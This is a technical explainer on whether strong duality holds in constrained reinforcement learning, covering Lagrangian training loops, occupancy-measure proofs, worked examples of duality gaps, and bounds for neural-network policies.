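# Does strong duality matter when training neural network policies under constraints?

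## Constrained training and Lagrange multipliers

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much reward as possible while keeping some other total, such as collisions, energy use or harmful text, below a limit. The usual method replaces the limit with a penalty. Training multiplies the unwanted quantity by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and adjusts the weight along the way. Strong duality holds when this replacement leaves the best achievable value unchanged. Under mild conditions, it holds for a learner that can adopt any behaviour. A neural network can represent only the behaviours its architecture allows, and its training works from noisy samples. In practice the weight often swings up and down, or training ends with a system that breaks the limit.

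### Policies, costs and limits

A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action available in a given state. For a robot, the state might be its sensor readings and the action a set of motor commands. For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a response. Each action brings a reward, and the return of a run is the sum of its rewards after each is multiplied by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps after the start and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Because both the policy and the environment involve chance, the goal is to maximise the expected return, R(π).

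Each action also has a cost, and a policy's expected cost, C(π), is the average over runs of the discounted sum of these costs. A designer sets a limit d, and a policy is feasible if C(π) ≤ d. States, actions, rewards, costs and limits together make up a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Its solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) defines CMDPs for any number of costs, each with its own limit, but a single cost is enough to show how the theory works.

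The limit applies to an average, so a feasible policy may still incur a very high cost on one occasion if lower costs on others offset it. The meaning of the average depends on how the designer defines the cost. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) recommends a cost of 1 whenever an unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected cost, suitably rescaled, is then the share of time the system spends on that behaviour, so a designer can set a limit such as "at most 1% of the time" without running any experiments.

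Constraints can also force the best feasible policy to randomise, whereas without them at least one of the best policies always picks the same action in the same state. The blog essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example and adds that ruling out randomisation can lower the achievable value by as much as the difference in value between the best policy and the worst.

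### Why designers set a limit and not a weight

A designer could pick a penalty weight instead of setting a limit. In *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of a suite of simulated robot tasks, Joshua Achiam, Alex Ray and Dario Amodei illustrate the two approaches with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving becomes profitable. The designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate and raise the fine until the car meets it.

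Nobody knows beforehand what behaviour a given penalty weight will produce. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) notes that the weight on safety has no straightforward relation to the resulting probability of staying safe, and that a large weight can produce a policy that is safe only because it never completes the task. Roy and colleagues measured how much harder it becomes to find good weights as constraints are added. They trained an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, keeping off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and avoiding an empty battery 99% of the time, and they tried seven values for each penalty weight. With the marker requirement alone, every weight satisfied it and many gave good navigation. With two requirements, 2 of 49 training runs produced a policy that met both and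 performed the task well, and with all three, none of 343 runs did.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, found a similar contrast outside reinforcement learning. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Twenty fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude all missed the target by more than a percentage point. When they let the weight adjust automatically, using the same twenty numbers as step sizes, fifteen hit the target. They concede that a finer search might well have found a working weight between 1 and about 2, so the experiment is evidence that a fixed weight is hard to tune, not that none would work. Their argument concerns requirements that must not be traded away, and they grant that a fixed penalty is the more natural choice for a soft preference with no clear threshold.

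### The Lagrangian and its dual

The self-adjusting weight comes from a standard construction in optimisation. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier, or dual variable. Every unit of cost above the limit lowers the score by λ, and every unit of unused allowance raises it by λ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. Once the price is fixed, nothing forbids a policy to exceed the limit. Maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward r has become r − λc, with c the cost of each action.

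The dual function g(λ) is the maximum of L over all policies at the multiplier λ, and a policy that reaches this maximum is called a Lagrangian maximiser. The dual problem is to find the λ ≥ 0 that minimises g(λ). D⋆ is this minimum, and P⋆ is the optimal value of the constrained problem.

Weak duality means that D⋆ is never below P⋆. If π is feasible, then C(π) − d is zero or negative, so R(π) ≤ L(π, λ) ≤ g(λ) for every λ ≥ 0. Choosing the best feasible policy and the best multiplier gives P⋆ ≤ D⋆. The proof requires no assumptions about the shape of the problem, and Sagnol (2019) stresses in *Convex Optimization* that the bound also holds for non-convex problems. The dual function g is always convex, because L is a straight line in λ for each policy and g is the upper envelope of those lines. Any local minimum found by searching over λ is therefore global, even if the search over policies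 has poor local optima.

The duality gap is D⋆ − P⋆, and strong duality means that it is zero. In a plot adapted from Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*, each policy is a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its expected return on the vertical one. P⋆ is the height of the highest point at or to the left of cost d. A straight line of slope λ is lowered from above until it touches the cloud of points, and the height at which it crosses cost d is g(λ). The dual problem is to find the slope that makes this crossing as low as possible, and D⋆ is the resulting height. If the upper edge of the cloud bulges upward everywhere, some line touches it exactly at the constrained optimum and the gap is zero. If the edge sags there, every line rests on points to either side and passes above the optimum, and the gap is the vertical distance between the lowest crossing and P⋆.

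Ramirez and colleagues discuss a one-variable problem with such a sag. Rewritten as a maximisation, it has reward 1 − cos x and cost sin x, with x between 0 and π/2. If the cost limit is 0.6, the best permitted x gives a reward of 0.2. The lowest line above the curve touches it at the two endpoints and has a height of 0.6 at the limit, which leaves a gap of 0.4. No fixed weight on the cost leads to the right x, because any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which exceeds the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, where the reward is zero.

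Even when the edge bulges upward, the only line that touches it at the optimum might be vertical, which would make the multiplier infinite. Slater's condition rules this out by requiring that some policy strictly satisfy the constraint, C(π) < d. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that Slater's condition and bounded rewards are enough for a zero gap when the learner may use any policy, because mixing policies fills in every sag in the edge.

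### Two responses to one prompt

The smallest useful example has one prompt and two possible responses. Response A has reward 1 and cost 1, and response B has reward 0 and cost 0. The expected cost must be at most 0.2. A policy is a single number p, the probability of giving response A, so its expected reward and expected cost both equal p. The best feasible choice is p = 0.2, which gives P⋆ = 0.2. This policy is randomised. The only feasible deterministic policy always gives response B, and its expected reward is 0.

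The Lagrangian is p − λ(p − 0.2), or (1 − λ)p + 0.2λ. For λ below 1 it grows with p, the maximiser is always A, and the value is 1 − 0.8λ. For λ above 1 it shrinks with p, the maximiser is always B, and the value is 0.2λ. The dual function is the larger of the two:

g(λ) = max(1 − 0.8λ, 0.2λ).

At λ = 0.5, g equals 0.6, and at λ = 2 it equals 0.4, both above P⋆, as weak duality requires. The two lines cross at λ = 1, where g reaches its minimum of 0.2. This equals P⋆, so the gap is zero. Slater's condition also holds, since always giving B uses none of the 0.2 allowance.

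### The training loop

Training searches for the policy and the multiplier together. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected return and expected cost from the results.
2. Improve the policy with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using r − λc as the reward.
3. Change the multiplier in proportion to the violation: the new λ is λ + η(C(π) − d), or zero if that comes out negative. The step size η is a small positive number.

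If the policy breaks the limit, λ rises and the next round penalises cost more heavily. If the policy stays under the limit, λ falls and reward counts for more. Step 3 is gradient descent on the dual function, because the slope of g at λ is d − C(π) when π is the only maximiser there. In the example, the slope is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 where always giving A is best, and 0.2 where always giving B is best. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 0.5 and step 2 finds the exact maximiser each time. The multiplier climbs to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 while the policy always gives A. Then the policy switches to always giving B, and λ drops by 0.1 a round.

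Paternain and colleagues analyse a version of the loop that solves step 2 almost completely before each change to the multiplier λ. That takes a lot of computation with a large network, so most implementations take a few policy steps per round and change λ slowly. A popular variant, PPO-Lagrangian, uses the penalised reward in PPO, a widely used algorithm that keeps each policy update small.

The loop brings the cost close to the limit more reliably than it brings the cost below it. Spoor and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian on eight simulated robot tasks with two limits each, ten runs per setting. In 4 of the 16 settings, the average cost over the last 5% of training was above the limit, by at most 2.75 on a limit of 25. A second update rule, which reacts to the current violation as well as its running total, ended above the limit in 7 of the 16 settings, once with a cost of 27.5 against a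 limit of 10. They tested this second rule with only one choice of parameters, so the comparison is weak. Individual runs also varied a good deal around these averages.

### What "does duality hold?" can mean

Someone who asks whether duality holds for a trained policy may have any of four questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

*Is the optimal value right?* Strong duality means only that D⋆ and P⋆ are equal. In the two-response example, both are 0.2. Whether they are equal in general depends on which policies the learner may use, and the 2019 theorem holds in its exact form only when the learner may use all policies.

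Knowing the optimal multiplier does not always let us recover the optimal policy. In the example, the optimal multiplier is λ = 1, which makes the Lagrangian 0.2 for every p. Always giving A (p = 1) therefore maximises it just as well as the correct p = 0.2, despite incurring five times the permitted cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier is enough.

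Training can converge despite a positive duality gap, and a zero gap does not guarantee convergence. The plain loop fails to converge on the problem with the sag, where the gap is 0.4 at a limit of 0.6, but Ramirez and colleagues reached the correct x at every limit they tried once they damped the multiplier's movements. Oscillation is also a concern for language models, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an algorithm to reduce it.

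The measured constraint may not reflect the true one. Training uses an estimate of C(π) from a batch of samples, and a policy that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data. Language models add another source of error, since the cost of a response usually comes from a second trained model, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). Suppose that the cost model in the two-response example assigns A a cost of 0.5 when its true cost is 1. The optimal policy then chooses A 40% of the time. Its measured cost is 0.2 and the duality gap is zero, but its true cost is 0.4, twice the limit.

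## Why the gap is zero when every policy is allowed

Paternain and colleagues proved their theorem for closed and bounded sets of states and actions, any number of constraints, and policies that can assign any probability distribution over actions to each state. If rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, D⋆ equals P⋆. Such results usually rely on convexity, but the expected return is not a concave function of the action probabilities. The proof therefore describes a policy by how much time it spends on each action in each state, which makes return and cost both linear.

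### Averaging two policies

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a small environment in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. An agent is either at home or away. At home, it can stay or try to leave. When it is away, it always returns home at the next step. It receives a reward of 1 for each step at home and 0 for each step away. Suppose that every attempt to leave succeeds, γ is 1/2, and the agent starts at home. If it leaves with probability x whenever it is at home, its expected return is 4/(2 + x).

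An agent that never leaves gets a return of 2, and one that always leaves gets 4/3. The average of the two is 5/3, but an agent that leaves half the time gets only 1.6. The return is therefore not concave in x, because a concave return would be at least 5/3 for the halfway policy.

The agent can still achieve the average. It could flip a coin at the start of each run and then either never leave or always leave, which earns 5/3. It could also skip the coin and leave with probability 0.4 on each visit home, which earns the same because 4/2.4 = 5/3.

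### Occupancy measures

The figure of 0.4 comes from the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected return is the sum of r(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ, and the expected cost is the same expression with c in place of r. Both are linear in ρ, even if they depend on π in a complicated way.

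The agent that never leaves spends all its time on staying at home. The agent that always leaves spends 2/3 of its discounted time on leaving home and 1/3 away. An equal mixture of these two measures puts 1/2 on staying, 1/3 on leaving and 1/6 on being away. To turn an occupancy measure back into a policy, divide the share of each state-action pair by the total share of its state:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′).

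For leaving home this is 1/3 divided by 5/6, or 0.4. A plain average of the action probabilities gives 0.5, which is too high because the agent that always leaves is at home less often, so its choices there should get less weight. In a state that the policy never visits, the formula divides zero by zero and any choice of action is valid; *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the uniform distribution. The two ways of averaging agree when the policy doesn't affect which states occur, as in the example with one prompt and two responses.

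With finitely many states and actions, a list of non-negative numbers ρ(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state s′,

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a).

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The equation balances the time spent in s′ against starting there and arriving from another step. It is linear, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, and the recovery formula yields a policy for it. The set of occupancy measures is therefore convex.

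The set of occupancy measures is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the corresponding result for long-run average costs, that the set consists of all mixtures of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures. Returns and costs are linear in ρ, so the achievable combinations of return and cost also form a polytope, as *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves for tasks of fixed length. The upper edge of the cloud of points in the plot of cost against return therefore doesn't sag.

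When there are infinitely many states, the proof needs a more advanced argument, which Paternain and colleagues take from a 1988 paper by Vivek Borkar. He proved that the set of occupancy measures is convex and compact, and compactness ensures that a best policy exists.

### From convexity to a zero gap

Let P(b) be the highest expected return among policies whose expected cost is at most b, so P(d) = P⋆. Paternain and colleagues call P the perturbation function because it gives the optimum when the cost limit shifts. Next, we show that P is concave.

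Take two limits, b₁ and b₂, with best policies π₁ and π₂ and occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂. For any α between 0 and 1, αρ₁ + (1 − α)ρ₂ is also an occupancy measure, so some policy produces it. By linearity, that policy earns αP(b₁) + (1 − α)P(b₂) and costs at most αb₁ + (1 − α)b₂. The best policy at this intermediate limit earns at least as much, so

P(αb₁ + (1 − α)b₂) ≥ αP(b₁) + (1 − α)P(b₂).

If no policy meets one of the two limits, P is −∞ there and the inequality holds trivially.

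Paternain and colleagues finish by citing a standard result: a concave perturbation function and Slater's condition together imply strong duality. The reason takes only a few lines. Some straight line touches a concave curve at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. Call its slope λ⋆. The slope cannot be negative, because a looser limit never lowers the best return. Slater's condition keeps it finite, because P then has finite values on both sides of d. Every policy π satisfies R(π) ≤ P(C(π)), and the line lies above P, so

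R(π) ≤ P⋆ + λ⋆ (C(π) − d).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ⋆) ≤ P⋆ for every policy π. Hence g(λ⋆) ≤ P⋆, and so D⋆ ≤ P⋆. Weak duality gives D⋆ ≥ P⋆, so the two values are equal. With several constraints, the line becomes a plane with one slope, and so one multiplier, per constraint.

The proof also shows that the multiplier is the rate at which the best return rises as the limit loosens. In the two-response example, P(b) = b for limits between 0 and 1, so the slope is 1, which equals the optimal multiplier found earlier.

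Without Slater's condition, there may be no optimal finite multiplier even when the gap is zero. In a one-state example, the action is any number a between 0 and 1, the reward is a, the cost is a², and the limit on cost is 0. The best return at limit b is √b, whose slope at 0 is infinite. The dual function is 1/(4λ) for multipliers λ above 1/2, so it approaches the optimal value of 0 as λ grows but never reaches it.

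When some policy does have room to spare, the amount of room limits how large λ⋆ can be. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that

λ⋆ ≤ (P⋆ − R(π̃)) / (d − C(π̃))

for any policy π̃ that strictly satisfies the constraint. Always giving response B in the two-response example earns 0 and leaves 0.2 of the allowance unused. The bound is then 0.2/0.2 = 1, which is exactly λ⋆. A policy with very little room gives a weak bound, and the multiplier may have to be very large.

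### What linear programming had already settled

For finite sets of states and actions, the result is much older than 2019. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* treats the problem as a linear program that maximises a linear function of ρ subject to the balance equations and the cost limits. A linear program with a feasible solution and a bounded optimum always has a zero gap, so Slater's condition is unnecessary here. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves the result in one paragraph and calls it standard.

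Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) give an even shorter proof in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The Lagrangian is linear in ρ and in the multiplier when the other is held fixed. Both range over convex sets, so by a minimax theorem in Altman's book, the maximum and minimum can be swapped without changing the value, which is strong duality.

Paternain and colleagues extended the argument to continuous states and actions by using Borkar's theorem in place of the polytope. They also connected it to the algorithms people use to train neural networks. Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning had paid little attention to the duality gap. One of the paper's reviewers at the NeurIPS conference could find no other work in the field that mentioned it.

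### The objection to Slater's condition

Another NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Paternain and colleagues thought the theorem might be circular. Textbooks usually state Slater's condition for convex constraints, and these constraints are not convex in the policy. Where the textbook version applies, it already implies the zero gap that the theorem is meant to prove. The reviewer also asked which reward functions satisfy the condition.

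After the authors replied, the reviewer acknowledged that they had clarified their assumptions and agreed that a zero gap under those assumptions is non-trivial. The charge of circularity fails because Slater's condition implies strong duality only when the problem is also convex. For example, the earlier problem with reward 1 − cos x has a positive gap even though x = 0 strictly satisfies its limit.

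The reviewer still considered it a strong assumption that a suitable policy exists, since a designer can set the limits freely. The objection has some merit when there are several limits, because each may be attainable alone while no policy meets them all. With only one cost, a designer can train a policy to minimise it and see whether it gets below the limit.

### Other objectives and long-run averages

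Ying and colleagues show that the zero-gap result also holds for constraints that are not discounted sums. In what they call a convex CMDP, the objective can be any concave function of the occupancy measure, and the constraint can be any convex function of it. For example, a robot could learn to match an expert's occupancy measure as closely as possible while keeping its expected cost below a limit, or to maximise its reward while staying within a set distance of a known safe policy's occupancy measure.

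The proof needs only a small change. A mixture of two occupancy measures now scores at least the weighted average on the objective and at most the weighted average on the constraint, and both inequalities are in the direction needed for P to be concave. Ying and colleagues assume Slater's condition and a policy class that can approximate every occupancy measure arbitrarily well. Training becomes harder because actions no longer have fixed rewards. An action's reward is the effect of spending slightly more time on it, which changes with the policy.

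The gap is zero whenever the whole set of occupancy measures is convex, but it can also be zero when the set is not convex. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) studies long-run averages instead of discounted sums, in environments where an agent can travel between any two states, apart from some that every policy eventually leaves for good. For example, suppose there are two states, the agent can stay or switch in each, and its policy's action probabilities never change over time. Starting in the first state, the agent can stay there forever, or move to the second and stay there forever. It cannot divide its time equally between the two without switching in the long run, because a policy that always stays in the first state never reaches the second. It can only come close, by switching very rarely, so the set of occupancy measures is not convex.

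Yu and colleagues prove that the gap is still zero. The set contains the whole interior and every corner of a polytope, and lacks only some of its boundary points. Interior points give returns arbitrarily close to the constrained optimum, and for every multiplier some corner maximises the Lagrangian. The theorem requires only that some policy be feasible, and they use Slater's condition only to bound the multiplier. They leave open the case where the agent can become trapped in different groups of states.

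### When the policy may not randomise

Restricting the available policies can create a duality gap even if Slater's condition still holds. Using a neural network is one such restriction, but banning randomisation is easier to analyse.

At any fixed multiplier, at least one Lagrangian maximiser is deterministic, so banning randomisation doesn't change the dual function or D⋆. But it can lower P⋆. In the two-response example, P⋆ drops from 0.2 to 0, and this drop accounts for the entire gap of 0.2.

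This gap disappears if the environment supplies enough randomness of its own. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) shows that every policy has a deterministic counterpart with the same expected return and expected costs if rewards are bounded and no single state has a positive probability of occurring, either at the start or after an action. If each prompt in the two-response example came with a random number between 0 and 1, a deterministic policy could give response A whenever the number was below 0.2 and earn the full 0.2.

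*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) builds on this result. In such environments, the combinations of return and cost that deterministic policies reach form a convex set, even though neither quantity is convex in the policy. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (2025) explains this geometrically. If the constraints fix certain totals exactly, every extreme point of the set of occupancy measures that satisfy them still corresponds to a deterministic policy. With finitely many states, by contrast, a constraint can cut through the polytope and create corners that only randomised policies reach, such as p = 0.2 in the two-response example.

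### Teams without a shared coin

Members of a cooperative team may each be able to randomise their actions but unable to coordinate their random choices. Chen and colleagues study teams whose members all see the state but choose their actions independently. In their example, the state never changes, γ is 1/2, and two agents each choose 0 or 1 at every step. The team earns 1 whenever the choices match. One safety score is 1 when both agents choose 0, another is 1 when both choose 1, and the discounted total of each score must be at least 1/8.

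With a shared coin, the agents could choose 0 together on heads and 1 together on tails. They would always match and earn 2, and each safety total would be 1. Without the coin, they choose 0 independently with probabilities p and q, and the return is 2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q). The two terms are the first and second safety totals. The best feasible choices, p = q = 1/4 and p = q = 3/4, both earn 5/4. Slater's condition holds comfortably, since p = q = 1/2 makes each safety total 1/2.

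The dual value D⋆ is 2, so the gap is 3/4. The gap arises for the same reason as with deterministic policies. At any fixed multipliers, the team maximises the Lagrangian by always choosing 0 or always choosing 1, and neither policy needs a coin. D⋆ is therefore the value a team could achieve with a shared coin, and the gap is what this team loses without one. Chen and colleagues prove that a team has a positive gap exactly when every optimal joint policy requires its members to correlate their choices.

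In terms of occupancy measures, independence adds quadratic equations to the linear ones, so an average of two solutions need not be a solution. A single agent's problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, but Chen and colleagues know of no such method for the team's problem.

### Uncertain dynamics

A robust CMDP allows the same policies as an ordinary CMDP, but the designer knows only a range of possible dynamics. The policy must maximise its worst-case return while satisfying the constraint in the worst case. Ghosh (2024) had pointed out that the usual convexity argument fails for robust CMDPs, and Ma and colleagues set out to construct an example with a positive gap.

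This example uses the environment with home and away. An attempt to leave home now fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the expected discounted number of steps away must be at least k. The return is lowest when the failure rate is 0.25, since the agent then leaves home most often, and the worst case for the constraint is a rate of 0.75. If the agent tries to leave with probability x and γ = 1/2, the worst-case return is 16/(8 + 3x) and the worst-case time away is 2x/(8 + x).

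Ma and colleagues set k to 1 and report a gap of 21/22. That figure is wrong, because the worst-case time away is at most 2/9 even for an agent that always tries to leave, so no policy meets the constraint. A smaller k rescues the example. If k = 1/9, the agent must try to leave with probability at least 8/17, and the best worst-case return is P⋆ = 1.7. For the dual, the Lagrangian at any multiplier is largest at either x = 0 or x = 1:

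- At x = 0 it equals 2 − λ/9.
- At x = 1 it equals 16/11 + λ/9.

The two lines cross at λ = 27/11, where both equal 19/11, or about 1.727. The gap is small but positive, at 19/11 − 17/10 = 3/110, or about 0.027. Slater's condition holds because x = 1 exceeds the required time away.

Their general formula confirms this number. Let p₁ and p₂ be the lowest and highest failure rates, and let q = (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). For any k that some policy can meet,

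D⋆ − P⋆ = kq × [ 1/(1 + (1 − γ)(q − 1)k) − (1 + γ(1 − p₂))/(1 + γ(1 − p₁)) ].

Ma and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their gap has the opposite sign. Without uncertainty, q is 1 and the gap is zero. Otherwise, the gap is zero at k = 0 and at the largest achievable k, where the best policy is deterministic, and positive everywhere in between.

This happens because the return and the constraint have different worst cases. At any single failure rate, the time at home and the time away add up to 2, so the agent trades one for the other along a straight line. When each quantity has its own failure rate, no single occupancy measure gives both, and the line becomes a curve that bends downward between its endpoints.

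Flipping a coin at the start of each run to choose between never trying to leave and always trying closes the gap. The agent then has a worst-case return of 19/11 and a worst-case time away of exactly 1/9. In an ordinary CMDP the coin is unnecessary, because some policy that randomises at each step has the same occupancy measure. Under uncertainty it can help, and Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved strong duality for robust CMDPs by allowing it. Ma and colleagues regard this as a change to the problem, since the classical definition has the agent randomise at each step. They propose an algorithm that doesn't use a multiplier.

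## How large the gap becomes for a neural network

A neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues bounded the effect of this restriction on the duality gap in terms of how closely the network can imitate any policy. The bound shrinks to zero as the imitation improves, but for tasks with many steps it is informative only if the imitation is almost perfect.

### The two-response example on a grid

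In the two-response example, banning randomisation created a duality gap of 0.2, because the constrained optimum fell to 0 while the dual value stayed at 0.2. The Lagrangian is linear in p, the probability of giving response A, so it always reaches its maximum at p = 0 or p = 1.

Now let p take any value on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1. Both endpoints are on the grid, so the dual value is still 0.2. The constrained optimum is the largest grid point that doesn't exceed the cost limit of 0.2.

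| Grid spacing | Constrained optimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (deterministic) | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 1/16 | 0.1875 | 0.0125 |
| 1/128 | 0.1953 | 0.0047 |

The gap is always smaller than the spacing, but it doesn't fall steadily as the spacing shrinks. With a spacing of 1/5, the value 0.2 is on the grid and the gap is zero. With a spacing of 1/6, the gap is 1/30. The multiplier doesn't indicate the size of the gap, because the dual function is the same for every grid. A training loop that finds the exact maximiser in each round therefore goes through the same multipliers and the same switches between A and B whatever the spacing.

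A restriction can also reduce reward without creating a gap. Suppose a network can never give response A more than 10% of the time. Its best feasible policy has p = 0.1 and earns 0.1. The restricted dual function is smallest at λ = 0, where it also equals 0.1. The gap is therefore zero, even though the network earns only half the reward achievable without the restriction.

### Three values in order

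Let P_θ be the best return of any feasible policy that the network can represent, and let D_θ be the dual value when the search covers only those policies. As before, P⋆ is the constrained optimum over all policies. If the conditions of the zero-gap theorem hold, then

P_θ ≤ D_θ ≤ P⋆.

The left inequality is weak duality applied to the network's policies. The right one holds because the network's dual function maximises the Lagrangian over only a subset of all policies, so at each multiplier it is no higher than the unrestricted dual function. Its minimum is therefore no higher than the unrestricted minimum, which equals P⋆ because the unrestricted problem has no duality gap.

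In the deterministic example, P_θ, D_θ and P⋆ are 0, 0.2 and 0.2. For the network capped at 10%, they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The network's duality gap is D_θ − P_θ, which cannot exceed P⋆ − P_θ, the total loss from the restriction. A network that can represent the constrained optimum exactly therefore has no gap, whatever other policies it cannot represent.

### Measuring what a network can represent

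Paternain and colleagues call a parametrization ε-universal if, for every policy π, some setting θ of the network's weights gives a policy π_θ with

max over s of Σₐ |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| ≤ ε.

With continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The distance ranges from 0 to 2, because moving probability m from one action to another adds 2m, m for the action that loses it and m for the action that gains it. The requirement applies to every policy, including bad ones, in every state.

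For a grid with spacing h, the policies hardest to imitate have p halfway between two grid points. The error in p is then h/2, and this error appears twice in the sum, so the grid is ε-universal with ε = h. The deterministic policies have ε = 1.

### Deriving the bound

The derivation is simplest if returns, costs and limits are per-step averages, obtained by multiplying their discounted values by 1 − γ. The expected return is then the sum of r(s, a)ρ(s, a), where ρ is the occupancy measure. The derivation also assumes that rewards and costs are at most 1 in absolute value.

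The argument begins with how far small errors in action choice can shift the occupancy measure. Let x be the sum of |ρ(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)| over all state-action pairs, where ρ_θ belongs to the network's imitation of π. At each step, the network's different choice of action adds at most ε to the difference. The rest of the difference carries over from the step before, and discounting shrinks it by γ. This gives x ≤ ε + γx, so

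x ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

We write κ for the right-hand side. At a multiplier λ, the penalised reward r − λc has absolute value at most 1 + λ, so replacing a policy by its imitation lowers the Lagrangian by at most (1 + λ)κ. When the policy is the Lagrangian maximiser, this bound implies that the network's dual function is at least g(λ) − λκ − κ.

The expression g(λ) − λκ is itself a dual function. It belongs to the same problem with the cost limit tightened from d to d − κ. By the zero-gap theorem, its minimum is P(d − κ), the best return under the tighter limit, so D_θ ≥ P(d − κ) − κ. The function P is concave, so tightening the limit by κ costs at most λ_ε κ, where λ_ε is the optimal multiplier at the tighter limit. The result is the 2019 bound:

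P⋆ ≥ D_θ ≥ P⋆ − (1 + λ_ε) ε/(1 − γ).

With several constraints, the sum of their multipliers replaces λ_ε. Larger rewards or costs scale up the corresponding term.

The theorem compares D_θ with P⋆ and leaves out P_θ, the value of the best policy the network can adopt. This omission matters because in the deterministic example D_θ equals P⋆, yet the gap is still 0.2. Having the network imitate the best policy under the tighter limit d − κ gives a bound on P_θ. The imitation exceeds that limit by at most κ, so it meets the original limit d, and its reward is at least P(d − κ) − κ. P_θ is therefore also at least P⋆ − (1 + λ_ε)κ, and the network's own duality gap is at most (1 + λ_ε)κ.

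The two-response example involves a single decision, so γ is effectively 0 and κ equals the spacing h. The multiplier is 1, and the bound is 2h. When the spacing is 1/8, the bound is 0.25 and the true gap is 0.075. When the spacing is above 0.2, the tighter limit is negative, so no policy can meet it and the bound gives no information.

### A missing factor in the published bound

Paternain and colleagues define returns as discounted sums, but their theorem has the factor 1/(1 − γ) derived above for per-step averages. Converting an average into a discounted sum means dividing by 1 − γ, so the factor for sums should be 1/(1 − γ)². Their proof omits this extra division when it rewrites the Lagrangian in terms of occupancy measures, although an earlier formula in the paper includes it. Their longer paper *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, which constrains the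 time spent in safe states, also uses discounted sums and makes the same mistake.

A small example shows that the printed inequality can fail. An agent earns 1 at every step until it enters a bad state, where it stays forever and earns nothing. One action is safe and the other leads straight to the bad state. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always acts safely earns 100. Suppose that the network can't push the probability of either action below 0.005, and that the cost limit is so loose that no policy comes near it. The network can imitate any policy to within 0.005 in each probability, so ε = 0.01. The best it can do is to enter the bad state with probability 0.005 per step, which earns

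1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 67.

The multiplier is zero because the limit doesn't bind, so D_θ is also about 67. The printed bound allows a loss of at most 0.01/0.01 = 1, which would put D_θ at 99 or more. With the square restored, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.01/0.01² = 100, so the true loss of 33 is within it.

For averages per step, the theorem is correct as printed. The agent's average falls from 1 to 0.67, and the bound allows a fall of 1. The slip matters for discounted sums, because small errors at each step accumulate. A 0.005 chance per step of entering the bad state becomes a 39% chance within 100 steps. Yet if the multiplier is zero, the printed formula implies that an error of 0.01 can never reduce the return by more than 1% of the largest possible return, however long the task.

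### What the bound requires in practice

Suppose returns are averages between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, the multipliers sum to 5 and ε is 0.01. The bound then allows a loss of 6 × 0.01/0.01 = 6. No policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is uninformative in this case.

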